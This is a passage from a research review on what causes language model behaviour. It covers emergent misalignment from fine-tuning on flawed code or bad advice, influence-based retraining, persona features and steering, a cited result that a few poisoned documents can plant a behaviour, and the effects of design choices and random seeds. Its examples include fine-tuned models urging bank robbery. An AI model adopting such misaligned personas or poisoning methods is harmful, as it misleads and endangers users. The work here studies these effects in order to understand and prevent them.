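When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the intent behind the code affected what the model learned. But Nadaf did not find this reduction in Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after training on the educational version.

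The effect does not depend on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wrote sets of 6,000 wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones.

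Some related findings are less robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that *realignment*, in which a few good examples seem to correct a misaligned model almost at once, depends largely on the length of the responses in the training data.

### Retraining on bad career advice

Most of this research sorted training examples into good and bad without asking whether some bad examples matter more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI used retraining to test whether some do. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 of Wang and colleagues' examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 9, counting grades below 3 as misaligned. More than 95 percent of the original model's answers were aligned.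 After fine-tuning, about 45 percent were misaligned.

Paulo and colleagues estimated each training example's influence on the misalignment of the model's own answers, using the same Hessian approximation as Grosse and colleagues. They weighted each answer by how far its grade was from the average for that question, so that properties shared by all the answers, such as being in English, would cancel out. They then removed or kept parts of the data according to the influence scores and retrained the model, with 12 runs per condition (four seeds, each with three data orders).

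| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| A random 5% alone | slightly more than with all the data |
| The strongest selected 5% alone | up to 60% |
| The weakest selected 5% alone | about 20% |

So the influence scores can separate strong examples from weak ones. One of the highest-scoring examples advises a landscaper to prepare for a career in interior design by watching home renovation shows. Another tells a mobile developer to wait for NASA to offer them a job as a lead scientist. A low-scoring one recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but hardly outrageous.

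Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. They used WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is, and removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference to the misalignment rate. They also had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and other qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did.

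These results do not rule out the possibility that a few examples are decisive and the thousands of others all have equal influence. To check, Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence into ten bins and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the top bin had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth of the data, and the model trained on the bottom bin had a rate about 20 points lower. The rates declined across the whole range, though not at every step, which suggests that influence forms a gradient with no cutoff between important and unimportant examples.

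Training on a random 1 percent, or 59 examples, produced little misalignment. But at 16 examples per update, the model received only four updates, which may have been too little training. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, training on the most influential 1 percent reproduced most of the effect, while training on the least influential 1 percent barely raised the misalignment rate.

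Influence rankings differ between models. All ten of the other models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, became misaligned on the same data. For car advice, the correlations between different models' rankings were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some were negative, although two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings were not clearly more similar within a model family. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores worked to some extent, but less well than using OLMo's own. A developer would therefore have to redo the ranking for each model.

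### Why removal understates the causes

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when more causes are present than it needs, as with the two web pages that state the same fact. The career advice is a similar case. A random 5 percent of the data is enough for the full effect, and the dataset can be divided into 20 such subsets with no examples in common, so removing one leaves 19. The small change from removing 20 percent of the data is therefore weak evidence of what those examples can do. Under the same ranking, removing the top fifth instead of the bottom fifth made a difference of about 15 percentage points, but training on the top tenth instead of the bottom tenth made a difference of about 40. The examples appeared much weaker in the removal test, where thousands of others could produce the same effect.

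Simple redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least influential fifth raised the rate. The results fit better if, once there are a few hundred examples, the rate depends on their average strength and hardly at all on their number. Let an example's strength be the misalignment rate that a few hundred examples like it would produce alone. Taking 45 percent as the baseline, the strengths in the ten bins run from about 65 down to about 25. If they fall in equal steps, then

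average without the top two bins = (450 − 65 − 60.6) / 8 ≈ 40.6

average without the bottom two bins = (450 − 25 − 29.4) / 8 ≈ 49.4

Paulo and colleagues measured about 40 and almost 55. The first figure matches the model and the second is too low, so the model is rough at best. But it also explains why a random 5 percent of the dataset does as well as the whole.

If the model is roughly right, removal tests can even get the sign of a cause wrong. Removing one example changes the average only if that example is stronger or weaker than the rest:

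| Strength of the example | Change in the rate when it is removed |
|---|---|
| 65 | −0.003 points |
| 45 | 0 |
| 25 | +0.003 points |

An example with a strength of 25 appears to protect the model, but a few hundred like it would make the original model misaligned in a quarter of its answers. The effects of removing each example sum to zero over the whole dataset, even though the dataset as a whole raises the misalignment rate by at least 40 points. Measuring all 5,900 removal effects perfectly would therefore not explain the increase.

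The strengths are spread across many examples. With the ten values above, the effective number of causes is about 5,500 examples, or 93 percent of the plain count. This is an upper limit, because strengths also vary within each bin.

The effect of a bad example depends on the rest of the training data. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000 and found that GPT-4o became misaligned when 25 percent of the health advice was bad, while for code the share had to reach 75 percent. At 5 percent, or about 300 bad answers, the misalignment score was still zero. Paulo and colleagues got the full effect by training on about 300 bad examples alone. The models and datasets differed, but the comparison suggests that a few hundred bad examples can cause misalignment on their own yet fail to when mixed with thousands of good ones.

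### From examples to a persona

Bad career advice, bad car advice and a plan to rob a bank have almost no content in common, so something inside the model must connect them. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why misalignment generalizes this broadly. Some attribute it to a harmful persona that was already in the model, others to the intent implied by the data, and others to properties of the training process.

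Wang and colleagues looked for a persona in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Then they steered the model with each of these by adding the feature's direction to the activity in one layer while the model wrote its answer.

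Ten features had the strongest effects. Adding any of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The most effective feature normally activates on speech by morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona. Several of the others activate on sarcasm or satire.

One proposed explanation is that the model learns many characters during pretraining, including some who would give terrible advice. Strengthening such a character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training strengthens it, along with its other habits. In support of this idea, models also became misaligned through reinforcement learning in which a grader rewarded wrong answers with only a score. A score carries far less information than a full set of written answers, so the broad behaviour must have been easy to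 reach from what the model already contained. The toxic persona also became clearly more active in models trained on only 5 percent bad data, before any misalignment appeared in their answers.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of the harmful answers that appeared after fine-tuning. In a Mistral model, the gradient of a randomly chosen insecure example aligned better with those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a randomly chosen secure example did 86.5 percent of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4 percent, where chance would be 50 percent. Texts on unrelated subjects can evidently push a model's weights in similar directions, though only slightly in the Qwen model.

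### What a single mediator would predict

A persona of this kind would be a mediator, an internal state through which many separate causes produce their common effect. If every training example acted through one mediator, and small changes added up, then

effect of example *i* on behaviour *k* = *a*ᵢ × *b*ₖ

where *a*ᵢ is how strongly the example moves the mediator and *b*ₖ is how strongly the mediator moves the behaviour. With 5,900 examples and 44 test questions there are 259,600 separate effects, but 5,944 numbers would be enough to calculate them all. Someone who could set the mediator directly would need only the 44 values of *b*.

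The formula also predicts that the examples will have the same ranking for every question. Paulo and colleagues divided their questions into everyday personal advice, safety, and the model's own worldview, and calculated influence scores from one group at a time. Each group's ranking predicted retraining results for the other groups almost as well as for its own. For one model and one dataset, then, a single mediator is a decent approximation.

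Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, built the mediator into data attribution. Ordinary influence functions trace a particular answer, so they tend to find training examples that share its wording. Kowal and colleagues traced the strength of a concept instead:

φ(*w*) = *v* · *a*(*w*)

Here *a* is the model's activity in one layer, *v* is the direction that represents a concept such as "evil", and their product measures how strongly the concept is present. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions returned training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept version returned examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

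Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, each half harmful and half benign. Retraining Qwen2.5-7B without the highest-scoring examples reduced its evil behaviour more when the scores came from the concept version than from ordinary influence. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model much more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, the model scored about 1 out of 100 for evil behaviour after training on the full mixture, and about ten times that after training on the selected examples. They conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment. But selecting the top examples also leaves out the benign half, which would otherwise dilute the harmful examples, so this result is compatible with the gradient that Paulo and colleagues found.

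The ordinary and concept-based scores had correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets and agreed even less on the fourth, but both are useful for filtering. This may be because many examples are interchangeable, so two quite different selections can change the same mediator.

### How much of the effect the mediator carries

If all bad datasets acted through one mediator, a direction found in one misaligned model should also work in another. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that it does. They subtracted the average activity during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones, and obtained very similar directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice.

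Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found limits to this agreement. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the code model's direction from the activity of the medical model raised that model's misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Format was part of the reason for the low similarity. Rewriting the medical advice as code, with the same content, reduced the similarity in a Qwen model to 0.46, and such changes of format roughly halved the misalignment rate on average.

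There seem to be several mediators, then, and which ones matter depends on the data. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Models trained on different bad datasets misbehaved in different ways, and steering with a single feature did not reproduce any of these patterns. Steering with the toxic persona feature, for instance, led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors.

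A stricter test is to block a proposed mediator in a misaligned model and see how much misalignment remains. Drake and Eberstadt removed a model's own persona direction from its activity, as Li and colleagues had done. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, worked with attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on different kinds of bad advice and ranked 368 heads in each copy by how strongly each head pushed the model's activity towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five of every copy. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

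| Intervention | Misaligned answers before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads, medical advice (Haseeb and Tahir) | 38.9% | 22.9% | 59% |
| Five heads, financial advice (Haseeb and Tahir) | 50.7% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Five heads, extreme sports (Haseeb and Tahir) | 41.7% | 11.1% | 27% |
| Own direction removed (Drake and Eberstadt) | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| Own direction removed (Li and colleagues) | 4.5% | 1.3% | 29% |

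The rates are not comparable across studies because the questions and graders differed, and Haseeb and Tahir used only nine questions. Even so, every intervention substantially reduced misalignment but left at least a quarter of it. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect, so the choice of heads matters. The remaining misalignment may arise through other pathways, or the researchers may have located the mediator imprecisely and blocked only part of it. These experiments cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

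Steering can do better than this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models and reduced misalignment to about 1 percent in the best cases. But successful suppression is weak evidence that the feature caused the problem, because strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty worked as well as weakening a villainous one. The features that were best at making Qwen and Gemma 2 misaligned did not reliably make misaligned models safe again. Steering with one feature made 62 percent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad data. Since steering can push a model further than its training did, the strength of a steering effect is a poor measure of how much the feature contributes in ordinary fine-tuning.

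Blocking the mediator during training gives a more complete result. Nadaf identified a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning, then removed them from the model's activations at every training step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the model failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. The intervention may have blocked the route from narrow to broad misbehaviour, or it may have prevented the model from learning the misbehaviour in the first place. Editing the weights after training did not work, and in one case the persona largely re-formed within the directions Nadaf had cleared.

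When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24 to about 50 percent. It rose in all three seeds they tried, but not when they steered in random directions. They think the persona is only one part of a distributed solution for openly harmful data like this. Whatever the explanation, a developer can't assume that suppressing a known mediator during training will reduce the behaviour it mediates.

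### Where the mediators come from

If personas exist before fine-tuning, they must have come from the pretraining data, and the list of causes becomes long again. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features they had used for steering. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and, for the sarcasm-related features, texts on many subjects that shared only a mocking tone. These results show what the features respond to, but not which documents created them, and the models' actual training data are not public.

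Fine-tuning on such documents did not reliably make models misaligned, even when Vetter and colleagues used the documents as answers to suitable questions. The models mostly became incoherent. Vetter and colleagues also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent after training on pairs inspired by random documents. Both the content and the form of the training data therefore matter, but Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of machine-written text was decisive.

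Emergent misalignment therefore roughly resembles the omnigenic model of traits, in which many peripheral genes act through a few core genes. Thousands of interchangeable examples change the model along a small number of internal directions, which account for much of the effect. The comparison is limited because different datasets involve different directions, and blocking the known ones usually leaves a good part of the behaviour in place. Still, it suggests that developers should look for the causes of a broad trait inside the model as well as in the data. For a given model and dataset, knowing a handful of directions can help predict the effect of an intervention better than 5,900 separate removal tests.

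Other behaviours have very few causes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a small, nearly constant number of planted documents can install a specific behaviour in models of very different sizes. Similarly, a single mutation can cause a disease even though thousands of variants influence most traits.

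## Architecture, optimizer and chance as causes

A large model learns from hundreds of millions of training examples, but the design of its training run fits in a short configuration file. The file specifies an architecture, a number of layers, an optimizer, a learning rate (the size of each update), a weight decay, a random seed and perhaps a few dozen other settings. These causes are easy to list, but their effects are harder to list because, until the network has data to learn from, the design contains no information about the task and only makes some ways of fitting the data more likely than others.

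### Two rules and a preference

Suppose a model is trained on three examples, in which the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the outputs 0, 1 and 2. The rule *y* = *x* fits them exactly, and so does *y* = *x*³ − 3*x*² + 3*x*. For the input 4, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 28. The examples don't determine which rule is right, so the choice depends on the learner's inductive bias.

One way to create such a bias is to penalise higher powers of *x* more heavily, as Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, does in a running example. With *w*ⱼ as the number that multiplies *x*ʲ, the learner could pick whichever of the two rules has the lower total loss, where

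total loss = squared error + *c* × (*w*₀² + 2*w*₁² + 4*w*₂² + 8*w*₃²)

The straight line has *w*₁ = 1, so its bracket equals 2. The curve has *w*₁ = 3, *w*₂ = −3 and *w*₃ = 1, which gives 18 + 36 + 8 = 62. Neither rule makes any errors, so the line wins whatever the penalty strength *c* is.

Wilson calls this a soft bias because it rules nothing out. If a fourth example with input 3 and output 9 arrives, it lies on the curve. The straight line with the smallest squared error is now *y* = 2.8*x* − 1.2, with an error of 10.8 and a bracket of 17.1. At *c* = 0.1 the line's total is 12.5 and the curve's is 6.2, so the curve wins. At *c* = 1 the totals are 27.9 and 62, and the line wins. If the learner chooses only between the straight line with the smallest squared error and this curve, its prediction for the input 4 is:

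| Penalty strength | Three examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 28 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 |

The penalty strength doesn't affect the prediction with three examples, but it changes the prediction by 18 with four. The effect of the fourth example is 24 under the weak penalty and 6 under the strong one, so stating its effect requires naming the penalty.

Large networks aren't trained with an explicit penalty like this, but Wilson argues that they have a similar bias toward simple solutions anyway. Trained networks with more weights often compress into smaller files than trained networks with fewer. This is probably because far more settings of the weights produce simple solutions than complicated ones, and more so in larger networks. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low loss. Networks found this way did about as well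 on new data as networks trained in the normal way. This suggests that the optimizer's own biases may help generalization but aren't needed for it.

Training data can give a network a property that its architecture lacks. Engineers designed convolutional networks so that shifting an image sideways would hardly affect what they detect. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have no such constraint, yet Wilson reports that after training on images they can handle shifts more consistently than convolutional networks.

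### What a generalization bound predicts

Wilson's larger claim is that mathematics from before the era of deep learning already explains why big networks generalize well. The simplest version is the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing any data, we give every possible rule a probability *P*. Then, for a rule learned from *n* independent examples, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √( (ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n* )

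If we give simpler rules higher probabilities, a rule that takes *C* bits to write down gets a probability *P* of roughly 2^−*C*, and ln(1/*P*) is about 0.69*C*. The formula therefore depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, and the number of weights doesn't appear in it.

Suppose a network misclassifies 2 percent of 50,000 training pictures and *δ* is 0.05. If the network compresses to 4,000 bits, the square root is about 0.17, so its error on new pictures is at most 19 percent. If it has a million 32-bit weights that can't be compressed, the square root is about 15, or 1,500 percentage points, and the bound is useless. Real networks do compress far enough for the bound to be useful. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 percent for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in the datamodels experiments. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea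 to a range of acceptable networks, which saves the bits needed to single out one of them.

The same mathematics addresses why networks generalize on real pictures even though they can memorise pictures with random labels, which many researchers thought standard theory could not explain. A network that has memorised random labels doesn't compress well, so the bound gives no useful guarantee about it. The preference for simple rules also has to suit the data. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains, the bound is tight when a rule with a high initial probability fits the training examples, and loose otherwise.

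All this explains the size of the average error well, but not which rule a network has learned. The bracket-checking networks in Wang and Murfet's experiment all fitted their training data, and the two algorithms they learned both have short descriptions, so a bound of this kind gives nearly the same guarantee for either. The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, and that source never produced strings such as ")(".

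Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, trained a small transformer on strings made of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. In every such string, the letters occur equally often and no *a* follows a *b*. They then gave the model openings in which an *a* does follow a *b*, such as "abaa", and checked whether it completed them with equal numbers of each letter. It did so 43.7 percent of the time, averaged over 20 seeds. They trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, which pushed one towards equal numbers and the other away from them. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but completed these openings very differently. Since such openings have zero probability in the training distribution, no amount of test data from that distribution could have told the models apart.

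### When the simpler rule is the wrong one

Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways. This matters for safety because the difference may appear only in situations unlike those in training. They accept that learning favours simple solutions, which Wilson treats as the reason networks work so well, but they worry that a crude shortcut may be simpler than the behaviour the developers wanted.

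Their argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same result. Compare a simple solution with an accurate one. Let Δ*ℓ* be the extra loss per example of the simple solution, and Δ*λ* the amount by which its complexity is lower. After *n* examples, the odds in its favour are roughly

ln(odds) ≈ Δ*λ* ln *n* − Δ*ℓ* *n*

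Both terms grow with *n*, but the second grows faster. Learning therefore favours the simple solution as long as *n* / ln *n* is below Δ*λ*/Δ*ℓ*, and the accurate one afterwards. If the simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher per example and a complexity lower by 10, the switch happens at about 117,000 examples. Until then, learning favours the shortcut even though the data unambiguously specify the right behaviour.

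The formula describes ideal Bayesian learning, but networks learn by gradient steps. Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which the two behaved alike, where small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. How far this carries over to large models is unknown. Lehalleur and colleagues also answer the objection that nobody will ever understand the path from data to behaviour well enough. They point out that interpretability research has already found a good deal of structure inside models, but concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

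### Changing the design and keeping the data

In practice, developers choose among a handful of architectures and fairly standard settings, so these are the useful ones to compare. For *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 saved copies of language models. Some were Llama-type and GPT-type transformers, and others used Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing each word with earlier ones.

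The researchers plotted each copy's loss on general text against its loss on a set of test tasks. Copies from one training setup fall on a smooth curve, which shows how well success on ordinary text carries over to the tasks. The researchers then changed one part of the setup, retrained, and checked whether the new copies fell on the old curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or switching between Llama and Mamba moved it slightly. Changing the model size, the length of text processed at once, the learning rate, its schedule or the weight decay hardly moved it.

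A comparison of models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, shows the difference in scale. The figures are average losses on five test tasks, where lower is better.

| Training text | Llama | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.78 | 4.75 |

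Changing the architecture shifts the average by at most 0.16, compared with up to 0.87 for changing the training text. The pattern is less consistent on single tasks. On one set of school science questions, the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu differ by 0.46.

So these few design choices seem to have few effects, most of them close to zero. But this method compares models at equal loss, and a good design may reach that loss with much less computation. The method also leaves out designs that fail. Most runs with Adam, a common optimizer, did not converge in this setup, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues excluded them. Some models from another group fell off the expected curve, possibly because they used the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention a training method that starts with a shallow network and gradually adds layers, which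 changes how loss translates into performance on tasks.

The larger limitation is that they measured average loss on test questions, which is the sort of quantity that Wilson's bounds describe. Two architectures could have equal losses on all five tasks and still differ in how readily they learn to flatter a user. Nobody seems to have compared architectures on propensities of that kind with the training data held fixed.

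### Changing only the seed

Researchers who vary the random seed do look beyond average performance. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer varied. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1 percent of the answers.

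McCoy and colleagues then used sentences on which a shortcut fails. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will accept the inference. On such questions, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent across seeds. Results on most other kinds of trick question were fairly consistent, so the seed mattered mainly where the training data did not settle which of two rules to learn. The models also seem to form two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the models relying on the shortcut and those using grammar in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

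The seed's influence also depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. Much of the variation between the smaller model's runs was luck with the particular test questions. With unlimited test questions, the standard deviation of its error rate across seeds would be about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the larger model.

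Training from scratch takes far more compute, and few groups have repeated it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. Nearly all their averaged measures were stable across seeds. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time. Only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, went clearly wrong, with sudden jumps in the loss. The weight statistics of these two runs looked unusual long before their scores fell, but a reliable forecast of the final scores needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

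Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 percent. These models are small and weak, and stronger ones would presumably agree more often, if only because more of their answers would be right.

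### Data set the odds

Experiments on a task with two competing rules show clearly how training data and random seed work together. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training data contained no questions of this kind.

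The researchers trained models with 50 seeds on each version of the training data, and every model answered the ordinary test questions perfectly. When the data consisted only of questions, none of the 50 learned the grammatical rule. The researchers then added a second task, copying statements. Most models learned the grammatical rule for questions if the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the singing unicorn example, but none did if the clauses came at the end of the sentence.

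With a mixture of both kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs kept switching between the rules throughout training. The others settled completely on one rule, scoring close to 0 or close to 100 percent on the sentences where the rules differ. Qin and colleagues could change the proportion of runs that settled on each rule by changing the mixture. When one kind of statement dominated the data, runs usually settled on the matching rule. But a 10 percent share of statements with the clause at the end was enough to split the settled runs between the two rules, and some seeds failed to settle whatever the mixture.

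A seed is a strange entry for a list of causes. In one particular setup, changing it from 3 to 4 can make the difference between two rules, so it is a cause in the full sense. But seed 4 has no tendency towards grammar that would carry over to another architecture or corpus. What a developer can usefully know is the probability *p* that a run learns the desired rule, which depends on data and design. Chance then becomes fairly easy to handle, provided that training is cheap. The probability that at least one of *k* runs turns out well is

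1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

which is about 97 percent for five runs with *p* = 0.5. The developer still needs a test that can recognise the good run, and the ordinary test scores in both McCoy's and Qin's experiments would have been no help. McCoy and colleagues suggested giving networks a stronger inductive bias instead, so that fewer solutions are equally attractive. That would use design to reduce the role of chance.

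### When an example arrives

A seed can change the order of the training data. Order matters if the same example has different effects at different points in training, and there is now evidence that it does. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a very simple network on the properties of a few living things. Such a network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. During the first stage, the example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. During the second, it hindered learning about sparrows, because the network had to learn how mammals and birds differ.

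Lee and colleagues checked this by leaving out one example, retraining, and following the losses on the others throughout training. The losses changed as they had estimated. They also removed examples for short periods only, which did the most damage when the example's estimated influence was at its peak. An influence score calculated from the finished network would not show this history. In language models, they observed similar sudden changes in the influence of certain tokens, at points where earlier research had found transitions in learning.

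In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) followed such shifts through whole pretraining runs. They scored each example by how much closer its update brought the weights to their final values. If a weight ends at 10 and an update moves it from 2 to 3, the squared distance falls from 64 to 49, so the example scores 15. They applied this method to 18 runs of Pythia models, including six sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and several runs from the PolyPythias collection.

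Early in training, literary texts were more prominent among the examples that moved the weights towards their final values; later, texts about science and computing became more prominent. This pattern was broadly the same across runs, except in one of the two that had gone wrong. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, almost no examples moved the weights away from their final values during the first half of training, but 8 to 10 percent did near the end.

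The shift came earlier in larger models, so the choice of model size affected when a given kind of text mattered most. Nishida and colleagues also separated two effects of the seed in the 160-million-parameter models. Changing only the initial weights barely changed the pattern, while changing only the data order changed it somewhat more.

However, movement towards the final weights is an indirect measure, and it doesn't show how the model would behave if the science texts came first. When Nishida and colleagues instead estimated how examples affected the loss on texts about a chosen subject, the move from literature to science did not appear consistently. The result is good evidence that an example's role changes during training, but weaker evidence about the order in which a developer should schedule texts.

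### What this does to the length of the list

In the simple case of the line and the curve, the strength of the penalty made no difference until there was an example that the two rules treated differently. Real designs also seem to act mostly by changing the effect of the examples, and the length of a complete list depends on how they change it.

If design were a separate cause, its contribution would simply be added to those of the examples:

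behaviour = *a*(design) + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ

If the effects of examples and design settings simply add, a list of effects for a million examples and ten settings with three options each would need a million entries plus about twenty. If every example's effect depends on the whole design, the list would need a separate entry for each example under each of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible designs, or about 59 billion entries. Dividing training into ten stages, to allow for examples whose influence changes during training, would multiply this by ten.

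A milder possibility is that a design strengthens or weakens the effect of every example by the same factor, in which case one extra number per design would be enough. This may be roughly true for model size. Khaddaj and colleagues found that changing the training text mostly affected small and large language models in similar ways, though the degree of similarity depended on the test and on the size of the small model. The average-loss results in *LLMs on the Line* also suggest that common designs learn much the same things from a given corpus.

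The results for bad career advice in the emergent misalignment experiments are less encouraging. Runs of one model with different seeds ranked the examples similarly, but different models often ranked them quite differently, which a factor common to all the models can't explain. The models were also pretrained on different data, so their design may explain only part of the disagreement.

A developer committed to one design needs only the list entries for that design, and can treat the random seed as a source of variation around them. Those entries may stop holding when the architecture next changes, and measurements so far suggest that this will happen sooner for a particular propensity than for average performance.

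## What interpretability finds inside the model

Emergent misalignment works partly through a few persona directions inside the model. If most behaviours had mediators like these, a developer could work with a short list of mechanisms instead of the long list of examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such mechanisms by breaking trained networks into parts, and they have begun to measure how much of a network's computation those parts explain.

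### Features and superposition

At each layer, a transformer represents each token by a long list of numbers called its activation. Attention heads update this list with information from other tokens. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) update it by processing each token separately with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result if it is large enough.

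Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) also adopts, is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are often directions in the space of activations, instead of studying single neurons.

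Two neurons are enough to represent three concepts, if the concepts have these directions:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept from an activation, we multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and add the results. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A network that ignores negative readings correctly finds only A. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B both appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works well when only a few concepts are present at a time. It also makes neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron here, for example, responds to all three concepts.

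### Sparse autoencoders and their errors

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network with which Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona, tries to undo superposition. Researchers train it on activations *x* recorded from the model:

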